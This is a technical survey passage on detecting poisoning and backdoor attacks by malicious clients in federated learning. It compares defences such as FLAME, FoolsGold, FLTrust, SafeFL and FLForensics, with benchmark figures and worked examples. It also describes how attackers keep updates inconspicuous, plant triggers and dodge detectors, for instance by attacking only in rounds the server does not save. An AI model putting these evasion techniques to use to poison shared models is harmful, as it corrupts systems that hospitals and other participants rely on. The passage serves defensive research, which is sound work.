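Shen, Tople and Saxena's Auror (2016) was an early example. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), the server divides the clients' values for each weight in the model into two clusters. If the centres are far enough apart, it counts that weight as "indicative". It then clusters the clients using only the indicative weights and keeps the larger cluster. Auror assumes that honest clients have similar data, so that only an attack would split the clients into two distinct groups. In the second example above, the honest 3.0 would form one cluster and all the other values would form the other.

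In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) object to using a fixed number of clusters. If there are no attackers, a method that always discards the smaller of two groups will discard honest clients. (Auror's distance threshold gives it some protection against this.) If an attacker plants several different backdoors at once, two clusters may be too few to separate all the poisoned models from the honest ones.

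FLAME deals with three kinds of backdoored model in three steps.

1. Some backdoored models point in a different direction from the others. For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. It then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being told how many there are, and sets the minimum group size to just over half the clients. There can therefore be only one group. The server keeps its members and leaves everyone else out of the average.
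2. Others point in an ordinary direction but lie much farther from the previous model, which gives them more influence. The server finds the median distance that all the clients moved and shortens any longer update to that length. If the five clients moved 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40 units, it would scale the last update down to a tenth.
3. A careful attacker's model may be unusual in neither direction nor length. The server adds random noise to the averaged model to blur whatever backdoor remains. The noise is proportional to the median distance from the second step.

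Nguyen and colleagues say that no server can detect every backdoored model, because the attacker controls both the direction and the length of the updates it submits. The first step of their defense is meant to remove the models that would do the most damage, and the other two steps limit the damage from the rest. Their proof that the noise is sufficient covers only linear models, so they rely on experiments for neural networks.

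FLAME is therefore more useful for robust aggregation than for detection. With 20 clients, the group needs only 11 members, so the server could exclude as many as nine honest clients with unusual data. That may be acceptable for keeping the model clean, but it would be a poor basis for withholding payment from those clients.

DeepSight, which some of the same researchers published in 2022, tries to separate honest outliers from attackers by inferring properties of each client's training data. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, it compares clients by how their models score random inputs, how much each client changed the weights that feed each output, and the angles between their changes to the output layer's biases. It groups similar models, marks a model as suspicious if its changes are concentrated in too few outputs, and removes groups with many suspicious members. The method assumes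 that an attacker trains on a narrower mix of examples than honest clients do. It should therefore keep a hospital with rare but varied cases, but it might remove a clinic that treats only one disease.

### When similarity is suspicious

Defences that trust the majority fail if an attacker can register as many clients as it likes. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) therefore treats similarity between updates, rather than deviation from the majority, as the sign of an attack. If each honest client has distinctive data, honest updates should differ, while the updates from fake clients with a shared goal will resemble each other more closely.

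In FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's updates over all the rounds so far, because updates from a single round are noisy. It then compares every pair of totals, focusing on the model weights that matter most to the predictions, and calculates their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each client's highest similarity to any other client determines how much its next update will count.

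Suppose A and B are fake clients with a similarity of 0.98, and C is an honest client with a similarity of 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. C's resemblance to A might count against C, so FoolsGold has a step called pardoning. Because A has a closer match in B, the server multiplies C's similarity to A by 0.3/0.98, which reduces it to about 0.09. It then subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, giving 0.02 for A and B and 0.91 for C, and rescales these values so that the largest is 1. Finally, a steep function pushes values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1, which leaves A and B with no influence and C with its full influence.

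FoolsGold works without an honest majority or an estimate of how many clients are fake. In one test on handwritten digits, Fung and colleagues set 990 fake clients against 10 honest ones, and FoolsGold still prevented the attack. In another, they set five fake clients against ten honest ones and varied how much data the clients had in common. The attack success rate stayed below 1%, even when every honest client held a random sample of all the classes. Training each client on randomly chosen batches was apparently enough to keep the honest updates distinguishable.

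FoolsGold performed worst against a single attacker, because a lone attacker has no accomplices to resemble. In a test on network intrusion data, it also penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with a lone attacker. An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make its fake clients less alike, but this makes each one less effective. Fung and colleagues estimated that, at one very strict similarity limit, the attacker would need at least ten fake clients for every honest client that held the relevant data.

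### When the two approaches contradict each other

Suppose five honest clients have data with so little in common that their updates are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Two fake clients send identical unit vectors at right angles to the honest updates. Krum's limit allows two attackers among seven clients, and it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. An honest update is at a squared distance of 2 from each of these neighbours, so its score is 6. A fake update is at distance 0 from the other fake and at a squared distance of 2 from its next two neighbours, so its score is 4. Krum picks a fake because it favours the lowest score, while FoolsGold gives the fakes a weight of 0 and the honest clients a weight of 1.

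Suppose four hospitals with similar patients send updates that have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each other, and a lone attacker sends one with a similarity of 0.1 to each of theirs. If the updates are about equally long, Krum picks one from a hospital. FoolsGold's formula gives all four hospitals a weight of 0 and the attacker a weight of 1, so only the attacker's update changes the model.

Fung and colleagues observed the first kind of failure in their experiments. Even with the correct number of fakes as input, Multi-Krum removed honest clients with uneven data and kept the fakes. They then combined the two methods, setting Multi-Krum to remove one client per round. On handwritten digits, the combination stopped five fakes and a separate lone attacker at the same time, which neither method could do alone. However, when there is no lone attacker, this Multi-Krum step will remove an honest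 client each round.

To choose between these methods, a server's operator needs to know how varied the honest clients are, which can't be determined from the updates alone. A consortium of similar hospitals that has checked its members' identities has more reason to worry about one compromised member than about fake ones. The operator of an app that anybody can install has more reason to worry about fake clients than about a single compromised one.

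### Attackers who stay within the honest spread

The malicious 0.8 in the second example was hard to detect because it was no more unusual than an honest update. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe several attacks that keep the false update as close to the honest ones as they are to each other. Peer comparison is limited against these attacks because a server that wants to keep its honest clients must tolerate differences as large as theirs, so it will also tolerate any harmful change within that range. Even small changes can add up, because malicious clients can all push the same way in every round, while honest clients' differences partly cancel out in the average.

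Such attackers can do more damage when client data is uneven. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two of these attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, against a range of defences on MNIST. When clients took one training step per round and had similar data, average accuracy under the attacks was 87.2% and 87.9%, compared with 96.9% without an attack. When the data was uneven, it fell to 27.6% and 26.0%, compared with 93.7% without an attack. The drop was much smaller on the CIFAR-10 photographs, from about 67% to 50%, and it nearly disappeared when clients took many steps per round.

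One attack copies an honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence on the model. No distance measure can reveal the copy as an outlier, though FoolsGold might detect the duplicates. The attack did modest damage, reducing average accuracy from 95.1% to 93.7% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 65.5% on CIFAR-10. Distance measures also miss free-riders whose invented updates resemble the average.

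Staying inconspicuous limits what an attacker can do, and cruder attacks were often more damaging. On CIFAR-10, sending random noise reduced average accuracy to 50.3% and reversing the update reduced it to 54.2%, while Min-Max and Min-Sum left it at 65.7%. These figures are averages over all the defences, including some that can't stop even a crude attack.

### The FLPoison benchmark

These results come from FLPoison, a benchmark built by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. They built it because researchers usually test their defences separately, against a few attacks they chose themselves. FLPoison covers 15 attacks and 17 defences. Eight of the attacks manipulate updates directly, and the other seven involve poisoned training data, mostly to plant backdoors. The team ran every attack against every defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven client data, and with one or many local training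 steps per round. That makes 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings.

FLTrust was the best defence against direct manipulation of updates. It compares clients with an update that the server computes from its own clean data, and it kept average accuracy at 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. The best method without such data was DnC, with 83.3% and 69.8%. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates lie farthest along it. Krum was less accurate than plain averaging with no defence on MNIST (58.4% compared with 62.4%) but more accurate on CIFAR-10 (60.2% compared with 57.2%).

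Krum did much better against poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 it cut the average attack success rate from 57.9% to 9.0%, and Multi-Krum cut it to 8.6% with higher accuracy. FLTrust, which did best against manipulated updates, left it at 46.3%. A defence's rank in one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its rank in the other.

BadNets, the simplest backdoor attack in the benchmark, was also the most successful. It uses only relabelled images containing the trigger. Averaged over the defences, it worked on 73.3% of triggered images on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on MNIST fell only slightly, from 95.1% without an attack to 94.2%.

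The MNIST results also test the assumptions behind the methods in this section. For the seven attacks that involve poisoned data, the figures in the table are averages over both training procedures.

| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.3% | 69.1% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| Krum | 15.9% | 42.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
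| Multi-Krum | 15.4% | 49.5% | 97.3% | 88.2% |
| Auror | 16.3% | 68.1% | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| DeepSight | 24.8% | 46.6% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| FLAME | 9.1% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| FoolsGold | 67.2% | 28.6% | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Every method that trusts similar clients became weaker when the data was uneven. Auror, which depends most directly on honest clients being alike, ended up about as vulnerable as plain averaging. FoolsGold was the only one of these defences to improve by more than plain averaging did, as expected from its reasoning. But the model's accuracy with FoolsGold was so low that it would be useless in either case. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame settings that don't transfer well between datasets. Another possible cause is that FoolsGold reduced the influence of honest clients that resembled each other.

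Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when client data is uneven. Against manipulated updates on uneven data, only FLTrust kept average accuracy near 80%, while the next best methods kept it at about 66%.

They also tested 5, 10 and 24 attackers among 50 clients on MNIST. From 5 to 24 attackers, accuracy under manipulated updates fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Krum's drop is unsurprising, since its guarantee covers at most 23 attackers out of 50.

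Some of these methods take the server much longer than plain averaging. Auror took 194 times as long, FoolsGold 1,634 times and DeepSight about 1.7 million times, partly because DeepSight runs each model on up to 20,000 random inputs. Averaging is so quick that the extra time for Auror and FoolsGold may not matter much, and Fung and colleagues' own version of FoolsGold needed less than 1.5 seconds for 50 clients. DeepSight's running time is more likely to matter. Neither DeepSight nor FoolsGold completed all the CIFAR-10 tests.

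FLPoison's main limitation for tracing an attack to a participant is that it measures only accuracy and attack success. It doesn't record which clients a defence excluded, so it provides no false alarm or miss rates.

### Newer methods

Recent work has focused on honest outliers and on attackers whose number changes from round to round. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by assuming that the server already knows at least two honest clients. In a hospital consortium, these might be sites the organiser runs. The server then proceeds as follows.

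1. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and reduces each update to a point on a plane. A malicious update that differs strongly in any direction should stand out more clearly here than among millions of weights.
2. It uses the distances between known honest clients to decide how close two points must be to count as neighbours, and clusters the points by density. Because updates change as training progresses, it sets this distance afresh in each round.
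3. It uses the known clients to identify the honest cluster. It provisionally keeps that cluster and any isolated points, which may be honest outliers.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. When the server clusters everything again, these can act as bridges to nearby honest points that the first clustering left out.
5. The server discards the artificial points and any real ones still outside the cluster, and averages the original updates of the clients that remain.

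Because the server trusts the known clients, it doesn't need most clients to be honest. Even if most updates in a round are malicious, it can look for the cluster that contains the clients it trusts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed the methods they compared it with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of news-reading data, with both low and high proportions of attackers.

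EnCAgg still relies on malicious updates differing more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. In the earlier example, if the server knew that the clients with 1.0 and 1.1 were honest, it would probably put the malicious client with 0.8 in their cluster, while the honest client with 3.0 would need a bridge across a gap of 1.9. The method should therefore help most with honest clients that are only slightly unusual.

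Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, avoid comparing the updates of different clients at all. KeTS, short for kernel-based trust segmentation, compares each client's update with its own previous one and uses other clients only to decide what counts as a low score. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If its new update points more than 90 degrees away from its last one, the score drops to 0 and the server stops selecting it. Otherwise the server calculates

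$$d = (1 - S) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ are the two updates and $S$ is their cosine similarity, and subtracts $0.1d$ from the score. A client with a similarity of 0.9 and a distance of 0.4 would lose 0.05. The server then draws a smooth curve showing how the scores are distributed, finds the last dip before 1, and averages only the clients above it.

An honest hospital with unusual patients should do well, because its patients are unusual in the same way every round. Gangwal and colleagues simulated 100 clients with uneven data, 20 of them malicious, and tried six attacks that manipulate updates. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 82% under every attack, compared with 83.8% for plain averaging without an attack. These figures are low for MNIST, where the undefended models in FLPoison reached over 90%, so the test may be weak evidence about fully trained models.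 Some of their charts are labelled "detection accuracy", but they define accuracy only for the trained model and don't report false alarm or miss rates.

Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS would classify a client with consistently poisoned data as honest, since its updates would be consistent too. They suggest adding a method such as the median to catch these clients, but this would bring back the problem of honest outliers. The scores also can't recover. In one test, attackers switched to honest updates partway through, and KeTS gave them all a score of 0 because of the sudden change. Gangwal and colleagues count this as a success, but a hospital that had just repaired faulty software could produce the same change and be expelled.

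## Can a client be judged by test data or by its own past?

If the updates in a round form two groups, comparing clients can't show which group is honest. EnCAgg avoids this problem by using a few clients that the server already knows. The server can also use its own labelled data, or compare each client's update with those it sent in earlier rounds.

### An update the server computes itself

FLTrust, the best defence against manipulated updates in the FLPoison benchmark, needs a small set of clean, labelled examples. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) call this the root dataset in *FLTrust* and use only 100 examples in most of their tests. Google, for instance, had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce such data for next-word prediction. Each round then works as follows.

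1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, as a client would, and obtains its own update, $g_0$.
2. For each client's update $g_i$, it calculates the cosine similarity $c_i$ to $g_0$ and replaces any negative value with 0. The result is the client's trust score.
3. It stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score:

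$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} \sum_i \max(0, c_i)\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). Client A sends (0.8, 0.6), client B sends (6, 8) and client C sends (−10, 0). Their cosines with the server's update are 0.8, 0.6 and −1, so C's score is 0. The server shrinks B's update to (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average of A and B is (0.71, 0.69). A plain average of the three original updates would be (−1.07, 2.87), which moves the first weight in the opposite direction to the server's update.

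The root dataset is too small to replace the clients. On MNIST with uneven client data, a model trained on the 100 examples alone classified 79% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for FLTrust. But 100 examples were enough to estimate the rough direction of training, and FLTrust needs no honest majority to do that. It withstood existing attacks on MNIST when 90% of the clients were malicious, whereas an attack designed for Krum defeated Krum with only 10%. Cao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the malicious clients know FLTrust's formula and optimise their updates against it. FLTrust withstood this attack with 40% to 60% of the clients malicious, depending on the dataset.

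The method depends on the root dataset resembling the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing an increasing share of the root dataset's 100 examples from a single class. The table gives the final model's accuracy under the adaptive attack, with 20% of clients malicious. Random guessing would achieve 10%.

| Share of root data from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack |
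|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 82% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% | 94% | 92% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% | 92% | 87% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 89% | 10% |

With 80% of the root data from one class, the CIFAR-10 model learned nothing even though every client was honest. The server's update presumably favoured that class, so honest updates that differed from it got low scores or none. Moderate skew did little harm by itself but made the model easier to attack. A hospital consortium that took its root data from one specialist centre could have skewed root data without knowing it.

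Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that holds for any number of attackers. The proof assumes that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same distribution, which is not the case when client data is uneven. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), which is not the case for neural networks.

FLTrust is also weaker against backdoors than against crude manipulation, perhaps because a positive score constrains an update's direction only loosely. An update whose cosine with the server's update $g_0$ is 0.2 gets a positive score, even though its component perpendicular to $g_0$ is about 98% as long as the whole update. An attacker can use that component for changes that affect only inputs with the trigger. The root dataset contains no such inputs, so $g_0$ carries no information about them.

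Measurements of how much this matters conflict. In Cao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, FLTrust cut the success rate of one backdoor, the scaling attack, from 100% to 2%. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 64.2% with FLTrust for a version of the same attack, hardly better than the 68.2% with plain averaging. Jia and colleagues gave the server 50 examples instead of 100 and let clients train for a full pass over their data in each round instead of a single step. Either difference might explain the result. Only Cao and colleagues' attackers multiplied their updates by 100, but this can't explain it because FLTrust rescales every update.

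### Testing each client's model

A simpler method is to run each client's model on the server's test data and reject the inaccurate ones. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, explain why accuracy alone is poor evidence of whether a client is malicious. An honest client's model may be inaccurate because the client has little data or trained only briefly, and a malicious client can score well by training on the test examples if it can get them.

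Their method instead examines the model's internal responses. The server trains a reference model on part of a public dataset and records how its last hidden layer responds to each example. It then trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise such responses as normal. In each round, the server loads a client's weights into the reference model, runs the rest of the public data through it, and measures the share of responses that the auditor rejects. If the auditor rejected 3% of the reference model's responses to its training examples and 5% of those to its test examples, the server would add the 2-point difference to the 5% and exclude any client above 7%.

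Raza and colleagues applied this to heart recordings and to movement data from phones. The server judges each client separately, so it doesn't need to know how many are malicious. It does need public data that covers every class and that the attackers haven't tampered with. Raza and colleagues admit this may look like a strong assumption but point out that many fields have such datasets.

### SafeFL: making the test data

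In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a server normally has no suitable test data, because it can't know how the clients' data is distributed. In their method, SafeFL, the server makes a test set from the sequence of models it has sent out. The settings below are for CIFAR-10.

1. For the first 25 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters, averages the largest cluster, and stores the resulting global model.
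2. It creates 100 artificial examples with artificial labels. To improve them, it picks a stored model at random, trains it for 15 steps on the artificial examples, and measures the distance between the result and the model it had actually stored 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the pixels and labels to reduce that distance.
3. It repeats the second step 5,000 times. Training on the artificial examples should by then move a model in much the same way as training on the clients' real data did.
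4. In every later round, it measures each client's loss, which is the prediction error of that client's model on the artificial examples.
5. It clusters the losses, treats the largest cluster as honest, and averages only those clients' models.

If five clients' losses were 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50 and 2.10, the server would keep the first four. Dou and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only the clients at or below the median loss, which would also drop the client with a loss of 0.50. This version drops about half the clients in every round, whether or not any are malicious.

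The artificial examples only need to produce higher losses for malicious models than for honest ones, whether or not they look like real data. Dou and colleagues' plots show this difference in all six attacks examined. When some attackers tried to ruin the model while others planted a backdoor, raising the number of artificial examples from 10 to 150 increased the share of clients that the clustering version classified correctly from 72% to 98%.

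SafeFL still relies partly on peer comparison. The first 25 rounds depend on the largest cluster being honest, and if it isn't, the attackers help shape the test set later used to judge them. The final step also needs an honest majority, and Dou and colleagues did not test it with more than 40% malicious clients. SafeFL uses one clustering algorithm for the models and another for the losses. When Dou and colleagues used the second for both, accuracy against one attack fell from 100% to 79%.

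The tests don't seem to cover a further weakness. Every client receives the global models that the server stores, so a malicious client could make its own artificial examples in the same way and check that its poisoned model has an ordinary loss on them before sending it.

### Predicting a client's next update

The server can also compare a client with its own past updates. KeTS relies on each update resembling the client's last one, but even an honest client's updates change as the global model improves. FLDetector (2022) allows for this change. As Dou and colleagues describe it, the server predicts each client's model from earlier rounds and flags the client if its actual model differs greatly from the prediction over several rounds.

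Such a prediction is possible because an honest client's data stays the same while the server knows exactly how the global model has changed. If the client takes one small training step per round, its update is proportional to the downhill direction of its loss, and calculus gives the approximate change in that direction:

$$\hat{u}_{i,t} = u_{i,t-1} - H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $u_{i,t-1}$ is the client's last update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves. The server has to estimate $H$ from earlier rounds. In a model with one weight, suppose the client's last update was 0.50, the global weight has since risen by 0.1, and $H$ is 2. The predicted update is 0.50 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.30. An update of 0.28 is close to this prediction, while −0.90 is far enough from it to be suspicious.

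As with KeTS, an honest hospital with unusual patients should pass. In Dou and colleagues' tests against one attack, FLDetector classified 89% of clients correctly when the data was even and 100% when it was most uneven, although they say that uneven data makes the predictions harder.

Jia and colleagues point out that FLDetector can't detect a client that trains normally on poisoned data, a weakness it shares with KeTS. An attacker that writes its updates directly can also make them consistent from round to round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that FLDetector is ineffective against such an attack.

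In Jia and colleagues' own test, 20 of 100 clients used an attack called "a little is enough", which calculates inconspicuous updates that plant a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of clothing pictures, FLDetector flagged all 80 honest clients and passed all 20 attackers. Misclassifying every client by chance is so unlikely that FLDetector must have separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their labels, presumably because the calculated updates were steadier than honest ones trained on random batches.

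### Loss reports from the clients

A lighter method needs neither test data nor predictions. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each client report its training loss along with its update. The server calculates how much the loss has changed since the previous round:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\lvert \ell_{i,t} - \ell_{i,t-1} \rvert}{\ell_{i,t-1}}$$

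The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 is a 5% change, and a jump from 0.80 to 2.40 is a 200% change. The server flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high, which might indicate a free-rider that isn't training. A flagged client has a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, then gets its full weight back if nothing else happens.

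Bhaskar and colleagues trained a digit classifier for 20 rounds with five clients, one of which manipulated its reported losses. The final model's accuracy was 84% with their method and 41% with plain averaging.

Plain averaging never uses the reported losses, so false reports alone couldn't have lowered its accuracy to 41%. Either the malicious client also sent harmful updates, or the two runs differed in some other way. The paper's description of the attack doesn't make clear which.

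A malicious client can also cheat easily by reporting steadily falling losses, such as 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82, whatever it is really doing. The server cannot check these reports. The experiment tested an attacker whose reports were erratic, which a competent attacker would avoid. Loss reports could still help the server notice honest clients with broken software, since these clients have no reason to lie. Losses are of very little use against a malicious client unless the server measures them itself, as it does in SafeFL.

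### SafeFL's comparison with other detectors

Dou and colleagues report how many clients each method classified correctly, which many papers in this field do not. Their main test on CIFAR-10 involved 100 clients with uneven data, all taking part in each of 1,500 rounds. The table shows the average share of correct classifications, first with no malicious clients and then with 30. Its first row is a hypothetical detector that never flags anyone. In the Trim attack, malicious clients push the model away from the direction of honest training. The scaling attack plants a backdoor, and in the mixed attack some clients use the Trim attack while others plant a backdoor. In the adaptive attack, the malicious clients know every honest client's model and the server's aggregation rule.

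| Method | No attack | Trim | Scaling | Mixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nobody | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| FLAME | 57% | 78% | 84% | 81% | 77% |
| FLDetector | 65% | 96% | 100% | 87% | 85% |
| FLTrust | 82% | 85% | 75% | 88% | 70% |
| DeepSight | 100% | 88% | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| SafeFL (clustering) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |

With no malicious clients, FLAME wrongly flagged 43% of clients in an average round, FLDetector 35% and FLTrust 18%. FLAME always keeps more than half the clients, so its rate could not have been much higher. SafeFL's clustering version and DeepSight flagged none. With attackers present, SafeFL clearly performed best, and FLTrust did no better against the adaptive attack than a detector that flags nobody.

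The error rates printed beside these accuracies need correcting. If $F$ is the false alarm rate and $M$ the miss rate, then with 30 malicious clients in 100

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7\,(1 - F) + 0.3\,(1 - M)$$

For FLAME under the Trim attack, the paper gives a false alarm rate of 9% and a miss rate of 28%. These would produce an accuracy of 85%, but the paper reports 78%. Exchanging the two rates gives 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.777, which matches. The clearest case is FLDetector under the mixed attack on STL-10, another set of photographs, where the paper gives a false alarm rate of 100%, a miss rate of 0% and an accuracy of 70%. With 30 attackers and 70 honest clients, a detector that flagged every client would have an accuracy of only 30%. The reported 70% matches a detector that flagged nobody.

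The arithmetic therefore implies that the two column headings are swapped. Dou and colleagues cite DeepSight's rate of 45% under the mixed attack as a sign that it flags many honest clients, but with the headings corrected, it would have missed 45% of the attackers. SafeFL's clustering version caught every attacker in that test and flagged 6% of the honest clients.

A different problem is that some of the accuracies reported for SafeFL's median version are higher than its rule should allow. The rule flags half the clients in every round, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% when all clients are honest, yet the paper reports 94%. With 30 attackers, even a rule that catches them all must also flag 20 honest clients, which limits its accuracy to 80%, yet the paper reports 90% for the Trim attack. Dou and colleagues may have calculated these figures in a way they don't describe. The problem doesn't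 directly affect the clustering version, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

Results also vary between research groups. Dou and colleagues found that FLDetector classified every client correctly under the scaling attack on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues, who also used 100 clients and uneven data, found that it classified only 40% correctly. Jia's group chose not to have attackers enlarge their updates, because this makes them harder to detect during training.

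### When attackers are rare

With the columns swapped, FLAME caught 91% of attackers under the Trim attack and flagged 28% of honest clients. If attackers were rare, most of the clients it flagged would be honest, as in the earlier example of 10 attackers among 1,000 clients.

| | 30 attackers in 100 clients | 1 attacker in 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 27.3 | 0.9 |
| Honest clients flagged | 19.6 | 27.7 |
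| Share of flagged clients that are malicious | 58% | 3% |

Most published tests resemble the first column, while a consortium of hospitals that has vetted its members is probably closer to the second.

The second column may be too favourable. FLAME's false alarm rate was 43% with no attackers, so with a single attacker it would presumably be nearer 43% than 28%. Only about 2% of flagged clients would then be malicious.

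Observing clients over repeated rounds can help. If the detector's mistakes were independent from round to round, the server could wait ten rounds and suspect only clients flagged at least seven times. It would have a 99% chance of catching the lone attacker, and on average fewer than one of the 99 honest clients would reach seven flags. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, and a detector may flag the same unusual hospital every time.

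### Temporary exclusion and expulsion

SafeFL's server leaves a flagged client out of the average for that round only, and the client starts afresh in the next. Dou and colleagues chose this design because malicious clients may attack in some rounds and behave in others, and because permanent removal could eliminate honest clients.

With a false alarm rate of 6%, temporary exclusion leaves an honest client out of about one round in 17, which hardly affects the model. If the server expelled clients at their first flag and the errors were random, half the honest clients would be gone after about 11 rounds and more than 95% after 50. A detector that is accurate enough for temporary exclusion can therefore be far too unreliable for expulsion.

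Temporary exclusion also has drawbacks. An attacker can try again in every round until an attack succeeds. An honest client that the server flags in every round is in effect expelled, although nobody decided to expel it or explained why. Bhaskar and colleagues compromise by reducing a flagged client's weight for a while but letting it recover.

To expel a client or withhold payment, the server would need stronger evidence, such as a long record of flags followed by a human investigation. Evidence linking the client to actual harm would also help.

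### Tracing a backdoor after the fact

FLForensics, the method that Jia and colleagues propose, is designed for cases where the defences used during training have failed, the model is in use, and somebody has found an input that triggers a backdoor. In the earlier example, this input might be a picture of a green car that the model labels as a bird. The server then works out which clients planted the backdoor.

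For this, the server must save the global model and every client's update at regular intervals during training, such as every tenth round. These saved rounds are called checkpoints. The investigation then has four steps.

1. For each client, the server calculates how much its saved updates pushed the model towards calling this picture a bird. If $x$ is the picture, $y$ the label "bird", $w_t$ the global model at checkpoint $t$, $\alpha_t$ the server's step size and $u_{i,t}$ the client's update, the influence score is

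$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot u_{i,t}$$

2. It calculates a second score, $s_i'$, in the same way for a picture without the trigger, again with the label "bird". Random pixels will do.
3. It clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive.
4. It divides the average $s_i'$ by the average $s_i$, first for each of these clusters and then for all of them together. A cluster whose ratio is no higher than the overall ratio counts as malicious.

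The gradient in the first formula points in the direction that makes "bird" less likely, so an update in the opposite direction gets a positive score. The second score protects honest clients that have many pictures of birds. Their first score is also high, because their updates push the model towards "bird" for almost any picture, including the green car.

Suppose the malicious clients average 5 on the first score and 1 on the second, while an equally large group of honest bird photographers averages 4 and 6. The ratios of the second score to the first are 0.2 and 1.5, and only the malicious cluster falls below the overall ratio of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. When Jia and colleagues left out the second score, the method misclassified 10 of the 80 honest clients on CIFAR-10 as malicious under two of the three attacks.

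They tested the full method on four image datasets and one collection of tweets, with three attacks on each and 20% of the clients malicious. It made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 tests. In the other four, the false alarm rate was at most 3.8% and the miss rate at most 12.5%. It also worked when the server had used FLTrust, FLAME or the median during training. In the CIFAR-10 test where the method missed the most attackers, the server retrained the model without the clients it had identified as malicious, and the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%.

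An attacker can try to leave fainter traces. The table shows some of Jia and colleagues' attempts on CIFAR-10.

| Attackers' behaviour | Attack success rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack in each round with 50% probability | 54.5% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Attack in each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 1.3% | 35% |
| Attack in every tenth round | 11.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
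| Put the trigger in random places | 10.2% | 0% | 30% |
| Use a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 12.5% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade FLForensics only by making the backdoor less effective. That is broadly right, but a backdoor that works one time in five could still be useful to an attacker. An attacker that knew which rounds the server saves could also behave honestly in those and attack in the rest, so the server should choose the saved rounds unpredictably.

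The last row shows a more serious risk. The backdoor didn't work, so there was nothing to trace, but the method still accused ten honest clients and no attackers. The fourth step makes this almost unavoidable, because whenever any cluster has a positive average, at least one must have a ratio no higher than the overall ratio, so the server accuses somebody.

The server therefore has to be sure that the input contains a trigger. Jia and colleagues' test for this correctly recognised 96% of inputs that exploited the backdoor and 98% of ordinary mistakes. But ordinary mistakes are far more common. If one reported error in 1,000 came from a backdoor, about 95% of the errors the test attributed to a backdoor would be ordinary mistakes, and each could lead to a false accusation. FLForensics also doesn't work for untargeted poisoning, where the misclassified inputs have nothing special in common.

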